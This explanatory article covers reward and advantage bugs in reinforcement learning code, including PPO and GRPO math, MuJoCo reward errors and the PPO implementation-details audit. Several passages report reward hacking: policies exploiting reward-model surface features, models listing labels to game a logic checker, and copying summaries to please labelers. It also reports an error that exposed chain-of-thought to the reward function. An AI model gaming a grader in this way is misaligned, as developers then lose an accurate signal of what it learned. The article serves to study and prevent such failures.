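# Reward and advantage bugs in reinforcement learning code

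## How a reward becomes a change in the model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and a learning rule adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to teach simulated robots to walk and programs to play Atari games, and more recently to adapt language models to human preferences.

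Training adjusts the model according to a numerical score, whether or not that score reflects what the developers want. The code calculates the adjustment from the score in several steps, and an error in any of them changes what the model learns, usually without stopping the training run. A reward bug is an error in the code that computes the score. An advantage bug is an error in the code that converts the score into a measure of how much better or worse the result was than expected. Training uses this measure, called the advantage, to adjust the model.

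### From rollout to advantage

The policy is the system being trained. It is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. For a robot, the state might be its joint angles and the action a set of motor forces. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that many implementations instead treat the entire response as one action, because there is usually only one reward, given for the complete text.

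Training starts by sampling a rollout from the policy. A rollout is one episode in a simulator or one complete response to a prompt. A grader then turns the output into a reward. For a walking robot, the grader may be a few lines of code that measure forward speed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grader is a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons of outputs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it is a program that compares a final answer with an answer key or runs generated code against tests.

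An action can pay off long after the policy takes it, so the algorithm adds up what follows. The return from step t is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks distant rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. RLHF implementations usually set γ to 1, which means no discounting.

A return means little without a standard of comparison. The value function V(s) supplies one: it is the expected return from state s if the policy carries on as usual. The advantage of an action is the difference that the action makes,

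$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. If the policy averages a return of 7 from some state, an action that leads to 9 has an advantage of +2. An action that leads to 5 has an advantage of −2, although 5 is a perfectly good positive number. Nobody can compute these expectations exactly for a large problem, so many algorithms train another network to predict V and build the advantage from its prediction errors, most often by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a weighted sum of those errors over successive steps.

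### The gradient step

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common form of the policy-gradient estimator:

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat{A}_t\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, the hat on A marks an estimate, and the expectation is an average over the sampled steps. Moving the parameters θ in the direction ∇ log π makes the action just taken more probable. The advantage multiplies this direction, so a positive advantage raises the action's probability, while a negative one reverses the direction and lowers it. The larger the advantage is in magnitude, the longer the step. The update is θ ← θ + αĝ, where α is the step size.

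The logarithm appears when the gradient of the expected reward is rewritten as an average that rollouts can estimate. In a single-step problem, the expected reward is the sum of π(a)R(a) over actions. Only π depends on θ, so the gradient is the sum of R(a)∇π(a). Because ∇π equals π∇ log π, this sum is the average of R(a)∇ log π(a) over actions drawn from the policy. Longer episodes work the same way, since the terms that describe the environment do not depend on θ and drop out of the gradient.

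Subtracting V(s) from the return changes the noise in the gradient estimate but does not bias it. The action probabilities always sum to 1, so ∇ log π averages to zero under the policy. V(s) is the same for every action, so V(s) ∇ log π also averages to zero.

Suppose a policy chooses between "left" and "right" and has one parameter, with the probability of right equal to 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 each action has probability 0.5. Right earns a reward of 1 and left earns 0, so the value of the state is 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for right and −0.5 for left. One update with step size 1, from one sampled action, gives:

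| Sampled action | Multiplier | Change in θ | New probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | advantage, +0.5 | +0.25 | 0.562 |
| left | advantage, −0.5 | +0.25 | 0.562 |
| right | raw reward, 1 | +0.50 | 0.622 |
| left | raw reward, 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

With the advantage, a sample of either action changes θ by 0.25. With the raw reward, the average change is still 0.25, but a sample of left doesn't change θ at all. If we add 10 to both rewards and leave out the baseline, a sample of right raises θ by 5.5 and the probability of right to 0.996, while a sample of left lowers θ by 5 and the probability of right to 0.007. The average change is still 0.25, so a programmer who checked only the average would find nothing wrong, even though the first sample in any actual run would make the policy strongly favor one action.

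Standard software minimizes a loss, so programmers negate the objective before passing it to the software. The textbook's short listing does this with a minus sign at the front of a single line. Without that sign, the probability of right in the first row of the example falls to 0.438, and it keeps falling with every further update.

### Reusing samples: PPO

Rollouts are expensive, and it is tempting to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that produced the data. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced, corrects for this with the importance ratio,

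$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. PPO then maximizes a clipped objective:

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

If the ratio falls outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, the clip function replaces it with the nearer end of that range. With the paper's suggested ε of 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

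In the two-action example, the ratio for right starts at 1 and is about 1.12 after the first update. Further steps on the same sample can raise it to 1.2, where the probability of right is 0.60. Above 1.2, the minimum is the constant 1.2 × A, whose gradient is zero, so the sample stops contributing to the update. For this sample, the clip limits only increases in the ratio. If other samples in the batch had lowered the probability of right to 0.35, a ratio of 0.7, the minimum would be the unclipped term, and the gradient would still raise the probability. A single large step can also carry the ratio well past 1.2, because the gradient becomes zero only after the ratio has passed that value.

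Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version that clipped with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version with neither a clip nor a penalty averaged −0.39 because it did very badly on one of the seven tasks. The method's success on these tasks therefore depended on the clip, even though it can look like a refinement in the code.

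### Comparing responses: GRPO

PPO needs a value function, and for a language model that typically means a second network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without one. For each question the policy samples a group of G responses, and the advantage of response i is its reward measured against the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

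where μ is the mean of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Every token in the response receives this same advantage, and the rest of the objective keeps PPO's ratio and clip. Take four responses, one correct with reward 1 and three wrong with reward 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the correct response gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A programmer who reaches for the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four inside the root, gets +1.5 and −0.5. The original formula has only "std" in the denominator, and both readings are defensible.

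If all four responses earn the same reward, the numerator and denominator are both zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors in RLVR, gives the formula with a small constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The group then contributes no gradient.

The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens in each response, then over the responses. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most libraries now average over all the tokens in the group at once. Two GRPO implementations may therefore weight the same response differently.

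*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and made a single update after each round of sampling. If that description is exact, the importance ratio stayed at 1 and clipping never changed the update. A bug in the clipping code would therefore have done no harm until a later run made two updates per round.

### The pull toward the reference model

Language models come to reinforcement learning already able to write, and a policy that chases reward alone can lose that ability. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF study, a model that trained for positive sentiment with no restraint produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" The usual restraint is a penalty on distance from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own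 responses of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

for a prompt x and response y, where the coefficient β sets the price of drifting.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a training method that skips reinforcement learning altogether:

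$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The policy π* is optimal because the objective, rewritten in terms of π*, equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

In the earlier example of left and right, suppose the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. At β = 1, the reward of 1 for right multiplies its weight by e, about 2.72, which makes its optimal probability 0.731. That probability falls to 0.525 at β = 10 and rises to 0.99995 at β = 0.1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a very large β keeps the policy at the reference, while a very small β concentrates it on the highest-reward responses among those the reference model can produce. A response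 with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

The formula can also be used to quickly predict the effect of a faulty reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimum unchanged, because Z(x) cancels it. A grader that scores every response to a question ten points too high therefore doesn't change the target, but one that scores only long responses too high shifts the target toward longer responses. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Reversing the sign of the reward changes 0.731 to 0.269. These predictions apply to the target, which a given run may not reach. The 2019 study estimated the optimal reward for its sentiment task and found its policy well short of it after two million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

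The standard RLHF method subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, before the code computes any advantage, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Many RLVR implementations remove the penalty by setting its coefficient, β, to 0, as *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes.

### Errors, choices and wrong intentions

An implementation error is code that does something other than what its programmers intended or stated. In a famous example from the 2019 RLHF study, a code reorganization introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The account is brief, but one explanation fits it. The quantity to maximize is r minus β times the divergence. Reversing the sign of the whole expression would reward the policy for drifting away from natural language, which should yield gibberish. Reversing the penalty's own sign as well would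 restore the penalty and leave only r reversed, so the policy would seek the lowest-rated text that was still fluent. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model soon wrote only those, even from innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem after it had finished.

Ordinary software tests rarely catch these faults, because a test needs a known right answer and nobody knows in advance what score a correct training run should reach. Results also vary between runs of identical code. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that final rewards do not show whether PPO is keeping its updates small.

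An implementation choice is a deliberate detail that the algorithm's description omits or leaves open. Engstrom and colleagues list nine in the standard PPO code. One of them, meant to stabilize training, divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of past rewards, so the policy never trains on the environment's raw reward. Such a choice can affect results as much as a bug does, and a team that works from the published formula alone will not reproduce it.

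Whether a line of code is a bug or a deliberate simplification depends on what the programmer meant, and code does not record that. Most simulated environments stop an episode after a fixed number of steps; the pole-balancing task CartPole-v1 stops at 500. The task could have continued, so the advantage calculation should include an estimate of the reward still to come. The official PPO code leaves the estimate out and treats the time limit as a true ending. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, published in the ICLR Blog Track, notes that the estimate should be included, but its own implementation deliberately omits it to match the official code. The omission in the official code looks like an error, but a programmer who knowingly accepted the simplification would have written the same lines.

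A misspecified reward is a different kind of failure because the code does what was intended but the intention was wrong, so reading the code won't reveal the problem. The 2019 study also has an example of this, in a policy trained on people's comparisons of summaries. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying. After training on 60,000 labels, the policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred its output to the human-written reference summaries in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The study suggests that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and that labelers who work quickly may reward what they can check quickly.

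Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high reward by exploiting a gap between what the grader measures and what the developers want. The gap may come from an error or a misspecification, and the update is the same in either case. With learned reward models, the policy often exploits surface features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that a set of such features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and at −0.12 with those of people, so a policy trained on such a model can gain reward by adding features that people, if anything, mildly dislike. Programs that check answers can also be exploited. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose tasks require a general rule but whose checker tests only the labels that the rule assigns to the examples. Models trained against the checker listed the labels one by one instead of inducing a rule, and one model did so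 on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

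## Reward functions that compute the wrong quantity

Some errors in a reward function leave the best policy unchanged, and others reverse it. The simplest errors multiply the reward by a constant or add a constant to it, and a little algebra is enough to predict their effects.

### Sign, scale and offset

Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's expected return by the same number, so the best policy stays the best. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking of policies, as the sign flip in the 2019 RLHF study did. A grader that is wrong often enough can also invert the signal, even if the code has no sign error.

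Many rewards are sums, and a sign error may affect only one term. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot in Gymnasium, a library of test tasks for reinforcement learning. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* documentation gives the default reward as 1 per step for staying healthy, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a control cost and a contact cost. The control cost is half the sum of the squared motor commands, so with eight motors and commands between −1 and 1, it is at most 4 per step. If a programmer added the control cost instead of subtracting it, driving every motor at full power would add 4 per step to the reward, as much as running at 4 metres per second.

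Scaling the reward by a positive factor matters when the objective contains a KL penalty, because the penalty doesn't grow with the reward. Multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty's coefficient, β, by ten. The same is true of an entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to keep its choices spread out, because the bonus equals a KL penalty toward a uniform reference, apart from a constant.

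The effect of a reward scale error depends on the algorithm. In plain policy-gradient code, a reward ten times too large makes every advantage, and therefore the gradient, ten times larger, even where the optimum doesn't change. The standard PPO code largely cancels this factor by dividing rewards by a running standard deviation. GRPO cancels it within each group, and because GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss separately, the balance between reward and penalty doesn't change either.

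Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because every policy's total reward changes by the same amount. If the policy can influence the length, a positive constant favors longer episodes and a negative one favors shorter episodes. A step penalty meant to make the policy reach a goal faster can therefore train it to end the episode without reaching the goal. Suppose a goal worth 1 is ten steps away, the policy can end the episode at any time, and there is no discounting. With a penalty of 0.2 per step, reaching the goal gives a total of 1 − 2 = −1, and ending the episode immediately gives 0. With a penalty of 0.05, reaching the goal gives 0.5 and is the better choice. The two choices are equal at a penalty of 0.1.

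A positive constant causes problems at much smaller values. Suppose reaching the goal ends the episode, and an episode without success runs for 1,000 steps. With a bonus of 0.002 per step, waiting gives a total reward of 2, while going straight to the goal gives only 1.02. Similarly, a positive constant on every token rewards a language model for longer outputs.

Designers of walking tasks add such a constant on purpose. According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* documentation, a two-legged robot earns 5 per step for staying up and 1.25 times its forward speed, minus two penalties omitted here. A robot that runs at 2 metres per second and falls after 500 steps earns 500 × 7.5 = 3,750. A robot that stands still for the full 1,000 steps earns 5,000. If the survival reward were 1 instead of 5, the runner would earn 1,750 and the robot standing still 1,000. The two totals are equal when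 the survival reward is 2.5, so an error in this number can determine whether the robot learns to run or to stand still.

### Reward errors in the MuJoCo robot tasks

Ant and Humanoid belong to a set of eleven tasks built on the physics engine MuJoCo. The tasks first appeared in 2016 in Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, which the Farama Foundation maintains. The foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, which announced the tasks' fifth version, estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them. The foundation keeps a version history for each task, and these histories record several reward errors in tasks that researchers were using to compare algorithms.

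| Task | Fault in the reward | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, Hopper, Inverted Pendulum | survival reward of 1 even on the step of a fall | up to 4 |
| Humanoid | the same, with a reward of 5 | up to 4 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | the same, with a reward of 10 | up to 4 |
| Ant, Humanoid | contact cost of zero with newer simulator bindings | 3 and earlier |
| Ant | no contact cost by default | 4 |
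| Humanoid | contact cost always zero | 4 |
| Pusher | distances from before the physics step | up to 4 |

Until version 5, the code gave Ant the survival reward on every step, whether or not Ant was healthy. Ant counts as healthy when its torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres above the ground and all its state values are finite. The Farama Foundation's documentation records the same error for *Hopper*, a one-legged robot, and for two balancing tasks, *Inverted Pendulum* and *Inverted Double Pendulum*. This was an implementation error, because in the version 4 period the foundation already described Ant's reward as given only for healthy steps.

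The error was small because, by default, the episode ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so a robot that fell could receive at most one extra step's reward. In Inverted Pendulum, where the only reward is 1 per upright step, an episode in which the pole fell on step 50 should have scored 49 but scored 50. Longer episodes still scored higher, and the best policy was still to keep the pole up. The ranking changed only at the time limit, where an episode in which the pole fell on the last step scored the same as one in which it stayed up.

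Early learning is more vulnerable to this bug. Many advantage estimates start from the one-step prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which equals the reward when an untrained value function predicts zero everywhere. In Inverted Double Pendulum, small penalties aside, the faulty code therefore gave an error of +10 both to an action that knocked the pendulum over and to one that kept it balanced. The corrected code gives the first action 0. The value function eventually learns that a balanced pendulum leads to more reward, but until then the estimate doesn't favor balancing under the faulty code. That would be consistent with the Farama Foundation's claim that the fix makes learning faster, although its announcement gives no figure.

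Version 5 still rewards some robots that most people would call fallen. Ant's health test checks the torso's height but not its orientation, so an overturned ant receives the reward as long as its torso stays above 0.2 metres. The code matches its description, so any fault is in the definition of healthy.

The rewards in Ant and Humanoid also include a contact cost, which is meant to penalize the robot for hitting things hard. In June 2019, a user ran Ant with random actions and found that the last 84 of its 111 observations, the contact forces, were always zero even when the robot was touching the ground. The user reported this on Gym's GitHub in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* (2019). Another user added in the thread that Humanoid had the same fault, and that the reward therefore differed between MuJoCo 2.0 and earlier releases. Two researchers with identical task code could be training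 on different rewards because they had installed different versions of the simulator.

The fault was still present in February 2022, when JamesKCS (2022) reported in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* that a check of ten million random steps had found the same zeros. The documentation recommended that anyone who wanted results with contact forces use an older release of mujoco-py, the package that connected Python to the simulator.

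Version 4 moved to new bindings but did not restore the contact cost. In Ant, the developers made contact forces optional and turned them off by default, which removed them from both the observations and the reward. In Humanoid, a bug kept the cost at zero. A December 2022 discussion among the maintainers, republished by Lightrun, shows that the change to Ant was partly an oversight. One maintainer conceded that the team had not considered how adding or removing the cost would affect the return. Another proposed a note in the documentation, which he hoped would make a version 5 unnecessary. Version 5 later restored the cost in both tasks.

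The missing cost could have had only a small direct effect in Ant. Version 5 clips each of its 78 force readings to between −1 and 1, sums their squares and multiplies the result by 0.0005. The cost is therefore at most 0.039 per step, or 39 over a full episode, compared with a reward of 1,000 for survival alone. Losing the observations may have mattered more, because the policy no longer received information about which parts of the robot were touching the ground.

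The Farama Foundation's documentation for Humanoid gives two conflicting versions of the force penalty. The formula caps the squared force at 10 and then multiplies it by 0.0000005, so the penalty could never exceed 0.000005 per step. The list of settings applies the cap of 10 after the multiplication, so the penalty could reach twice the survival reward. A programmer who rebuilt the task from the formula alone could get a penalty that has practically no effect.

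**Rewards computed at the wrong moment.** In Pusher, a robot arm has to push an object to a target. The Farama Foundation's *Pusher* documentation records that, until version 5, the code calculated two of the three reward terms, the object's distance from the target and the fingertip's distance from the object, before the physics step. These terms therefore scored each action on the position that earlier actions had produced. Suppose the arm pushes the object from 0.30 to 0.25 metres from the target and then knocks it away to 0.40. If the reward is just the negative of the object's distance from the target, the good push should receive −0.25 and the bad one −0.40. The faulty code gave them −0.30 and −0.25, so the bad push scored higher.

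Over a whole episode most of this damage disappears. Write d(s) for the combined distance penalty in state s and c(a) for the cost of action a. The faulty return over T steps is

$$-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[d(s_t)+c(a_t)\right] = -d(s_0)-\gamma\sum_{t=0}^{T-2}\gamma^t d(s_{t+1})-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c(a_t)$$

The policy has no influence on the starting state s₀. Every later distance still counts, but one step late and with an extra factor γ. At γ = 0.99, this reduces the weight of distances by 1% relative to the cost of moving. The distance after the last action is never counted, so the best last action is to apply no force. An algorithm that adds up rewards over many steps should be barely affected, while one that uses only the immediate reward would learn nothing about where an action moves the object.

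A similar mistake was far more damaging in AntMaze, where an ant has to find its way to a goal. In one mode of the task, the goal moves once the ant reaches it. The code moved the goal before computing the reward, so it compared the ant's position with the new goal, and the reward was always zero. Pusher's late reward still depended on what the arm did, but AntMaze's reward in this mode was the same whatever the ant did. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for Gymnasium-Robotics, a companion library, date the fix to September 2023.

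In its *MuJoCo* overview, the Farama Foundation recommends version 5 of the environments and keeps version 4 available so that researchers can reproduce earlier work. It warns that training performance differs between the two versions, although HalfCheetah, a running robot, behaves identically in both and Pusher behaves almost identically. Pusher's similarity is consistent with the algebra above, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward fix, because version 5 also corrected the density of Pusher's object, which had been lower than that of air.

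Ant and Humanoid scores from version 3 and version 4 are not directly comparable either. A report of an Ant score should therefore include the version number and, for version 3 or earlier, the mujoco-py release.

Version 5 also fixed the list of individual reward terms that the tasks return for inspection. In Ant, the entry for control cost sometimes held the contact cost, and in Pusher, it omitted the weight applied to the control cost. These errors did not affect the policy, but they would have misled a programmer checking the reward term by term, which is the natural way to look for the other reward bugs.

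### Missing and unintended input

A correct formula still gives the wrong reward if its input never arrives. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe such a failure in a project that taught language models to reason in Greek. After supervised training, one of their models still often ignored an explicit instruction to reason in English about a Greek question. It obeyed on 44.8% of items. They tried to improve this with GRPO and a reward made of five terms:

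- a correct final answer
- reasoning in the language of the question, or in the language that an instruction asks for
- an answer line in the requested format
- finishing within the token limit
- obeying an instruction about the reasoning language

They planned four training runs with the same data and random seed. Three used different combinations of the terms, and the fourth used random rewards as a control.

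In a pilot, the reward function did not receive the field that held the instruction. The obedience term scored zero for every response, and the program raised no error. Under GRPO, a term that is equal for all eight responses to a prompt cancels out of the advantages, so a run meant to teach obedience trained without the obedience term. If the language term relied on the same field, it would have rewarded reasoning in the language of the question even when the instruction asked for the other language.

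The final results suggest that the bug could have changed the study's conclusion. With the field in place, the run that included the obedience term reached 53.9%. The run with the other four terms reached 45.9%, and the random-reward control reached 44.1%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had decided in advance to treat a rise of less than 5 percentage points as no effect. If the field had been missing from the main experiment, the obedience run would probably have ended near 45.9%, and they would have reported that rewards do not improve obedience. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact gap is uncertain.

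Before training, the reward function had to pass 28 adversarial tests, with inputs such as fluent Greek filler containing no calculation, or a list of numbers in place of an answer. Writing these tests exposed three ways to cheat the draft reward. But the tests missed this bug because they passed input directly to the function, and the bug was in the code that should have supplied that input during training.

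The team added two checks on the data. The training program now won't start the obedience run if the prompts contain no instructions, and at the end it confirms that prompts with instructions reached the reward function. The second check is needed because the pilot's failure occurred between the prompts and the reward, where the first check can't detect it. Neither check would detect an instruction that arrived with the wrong content. To help find such errors, the team stored every response with its score on each term, so that someone could trace a suspicious number back to the text that produced it.

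A reward term can also get stuck at zero even when it receives all its input. The same team first limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and about 90% of them reached the limit. Unfinished responses got no credit for correctness, so the model mostly learned to finish its responses and format its answers. The team then raised the limit to 1,536. The correctness code had no bug, and a check that it received its input would have passed. Logging how much each term varies within a group of responses would have revealed both failures, because in both a term had almost stopped varying.

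The opposite fault is passing the reward function input that it should not receive. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that a technical error had passed the model's reasoning text to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood argues that reading 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward function would probably have exposed the error, provided the reader knew what to look for. At a rate of 8%, the chance that 100 independent samples all miss the error is about 1 in 4,000.

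## The audit of PPO's unstated details

PPO's standard code changes the reward again between the reward function and the policy update, in ways the 2017 paper barely describes. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues audited this code to find out why PPO scored higher than trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the older algorithm that PPO was designed to simplify. TRPO limits the KL divergence between successive policies with a compute-heavy second-order calculation. PPO uses the clip instead, and many researchers credited the clip for PPO's higher scores.

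The audit found nine "code-level optimizations" in OpenAI's PPO code that the TRPO baseline lacked:

- value-function clipping, which limits how far an update moves each value prediction
- reward scaling, which divides each reward by a running standard deviation
- orthogonal initialization of the network weights, with a different scale for each layer
- a learning rate that falls during training
- reward clipping, usually to between −5 and 5 or −10 and 10
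- observation normalization, which gives the inputs mean 0 and variance 1
- observation clipping, usually to between −10 and 10
- hyperbolic tangent activations between layers
- gradient clipping, which shrinks the overall gradient if its length exceeds 0.5

### Reward scaling and reward clipping

To scale rewards, the code keeps a running discounted sum R. At each step it multiplies R by γ and adds the new reward:

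$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t$$

The code then adds the sum R_t to its record, computes the standard deviation of all the sums recorded so far, and divides the reward r_t by the result. It doesn't subtract the mean. Subtracting it would shift every reward by a constant, which can change whether the policy prefers long or short episodes.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and a robot earns a reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps, then improves and earns 5 per step for another 1,000.

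| Step | Reward | Running sum R | Standard deviation so far | Scaled value of a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.99 | 0.495 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 1 | 63.4 | 18.1 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 19.9 | 0.050 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 500 | 194 | 0.0052 |

The extreme value at step 2 lasts only a few steps, but even between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the weight of the same reward falls by a factor of ten. The improved robot's reward of 5 is scaled to 0.026, about half the scaled value of a reward of 1 at step 1,000. A programmer who plotted the scaled rewards to check progress would see them decline while the robot was getting better.

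Taken literally, the listing that Engstrom and colleagues published divides by zero at the first step. It also doesn't show whether R restarts at zero with each episode. Restarting makes almost no difference in this example, but it would matter in a task with short episodes.

The code clips rewards after scaling them, so the clip mostly affects the start of training. At step 2 in the example, a reward of 6 would become 12.1 and the code would cut it to 10. At step 2,000, the same reward would become 0.031 and pass unchanged. According to the ICLR Blog Track catalogue of PPO details, by Shengyi Huang and colleagues, there is no clear evidence that clipping scaled rewards helps learning.

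For Atari games, the code clips rewards far more aggressively, keeping only the sign of each one. Hitting two 1-point targets then counts for more than hitting one 100-point target, so the best policy for the clipped reward may not be the best policy for the game. Mnih and colleagues used this clipping in a 2015 study of Atari games because it made it easier to use one learning rate for games with very different scores, but they acknowledged that it could hurt performance.

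### Value-function clipping

The PPO paper fits the value function by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction V and a target. The standard code minimizes a different quantity:

$$L^V = \max\left[(V - V_{\text{targ}})^2,\ \left(\text{clip}(V, V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon, V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon) - V_{\text{targ}}\right)^2\right]$$

where V_old is the prediction before the update and ε has the same value as in the ratio clip.

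For example, the old prediction might be 5, the target 10 and ε 0.2. If V rises to 5.1, the plain and clipped squared errors both equal 4.9², and the gradient keeps pushing V upward. If V reaches 6, the plain squared error is 16, but the clipped prediction is 5.2 and its squared error is 23.04. The loss uses the larger value, which doesn't depend on V, so the gradient is zero and this sample stops correcting the prediction while it is still 4 short of the target. If V moves the wrong way, to 4, the plain squared error of 36 is larger and the gradient still pulls V back.

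The ε of 0.2 here is in units of return, so reward scaling determines how restrictive value clipping is. The value function could learn only very slowly if returns were in the thousands, while the clip would seldom matter if they were near 1. A programmer who copies only the reward scaling or only the value clipping therefore gets a different algorithm.

### Separating the algorithm from its code

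Engstrom and colleagues had the resources for a full ablation of only four optimizations: value clipping, reward scaling, initialization and the falling learning rate. They trained PPO with all 16 on-off combinations on Humanoid and on Walker2d, another simulated two-legged walker. For each combination, they tried several learning rates with five random seeds and kept the best rate. They found that reward scaling, initialization and the falling learning rate each had a significant effect and that PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores, but they did not report the same for value clipping.

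They then compared PPO and TRPO on three tasks, each with and without the code-level optimizations. PPO without them is called PPO-M, and TRPO with them is called TRPO+. The table also includes PPO without the ratio clip. Each score is an average over at least 80 trained agents.

| Variant | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
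| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without ratio clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Without the optimizations, PPO scored slightly below TRPO on Walker2d and slightly above it on Hopper and Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues defined the algorithmic improvement as the larger of the two gaps between PPO and TRPO variants with the same code details, and the code-level improvement as the larger of the two gaps between versions of the same algorithm with and without those details. The algorithmic improvement was 242 on Walker2d, 99 on Hopper and 224 on Humanoid, compared with code-level improvements of 557, 421 and 444.

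These numbers are maximums of absolute differences, although the paper calls them averages, so they don't show whether an effect was positive or negative. The 224 for Humanoid, for example, is the amount by which TRPO+ beat PPO. Averaging the signed differences instead splits the full gap between PPO and TRPO into a part from the code and a part from the update rule. On Walker2d, PPO led TRPO by 501 points, with 408 from the code and 93 from the update rule. On Hopper, the code accounted for 397 of the 470 points. On Humanoid, the code raised PPO's score by 288 points and the update rule lowered it by 68. The paper's conclusion that the code details mattered more still holds under this stricter calculation.

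The comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers searched over which optimizations to use for TRPO+ and let its KL limit change during training, while PPO used the fixed set from OpenAI's code. This extra freedom may explain part of TRPO+'s lead on Humanoid. The Humanoid scores are low. If the robot earned 5 points per step for staying up, a score of 1,030 corresponds to about 200 of a possible 1,000 steps, so all the variants were probably still falling over early.

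### Whether the ratio clip keeps updates small

Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest importance ratio during training on Humanoid consistently exceeded 1 + ε, with or without the code-level optimizations. The clip acts only after a ratio has left the range, so it can't prevent a single large step. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective.

The average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. In PPO-M it tended to rise throughout training, while in full PPO it peaked about halfway and then fell. The falling learning rate is a likely cause, although the experiment did not isolate it. In any case, details outside the published objective changed how far each update moved the policy, which the clip is supposed to control.

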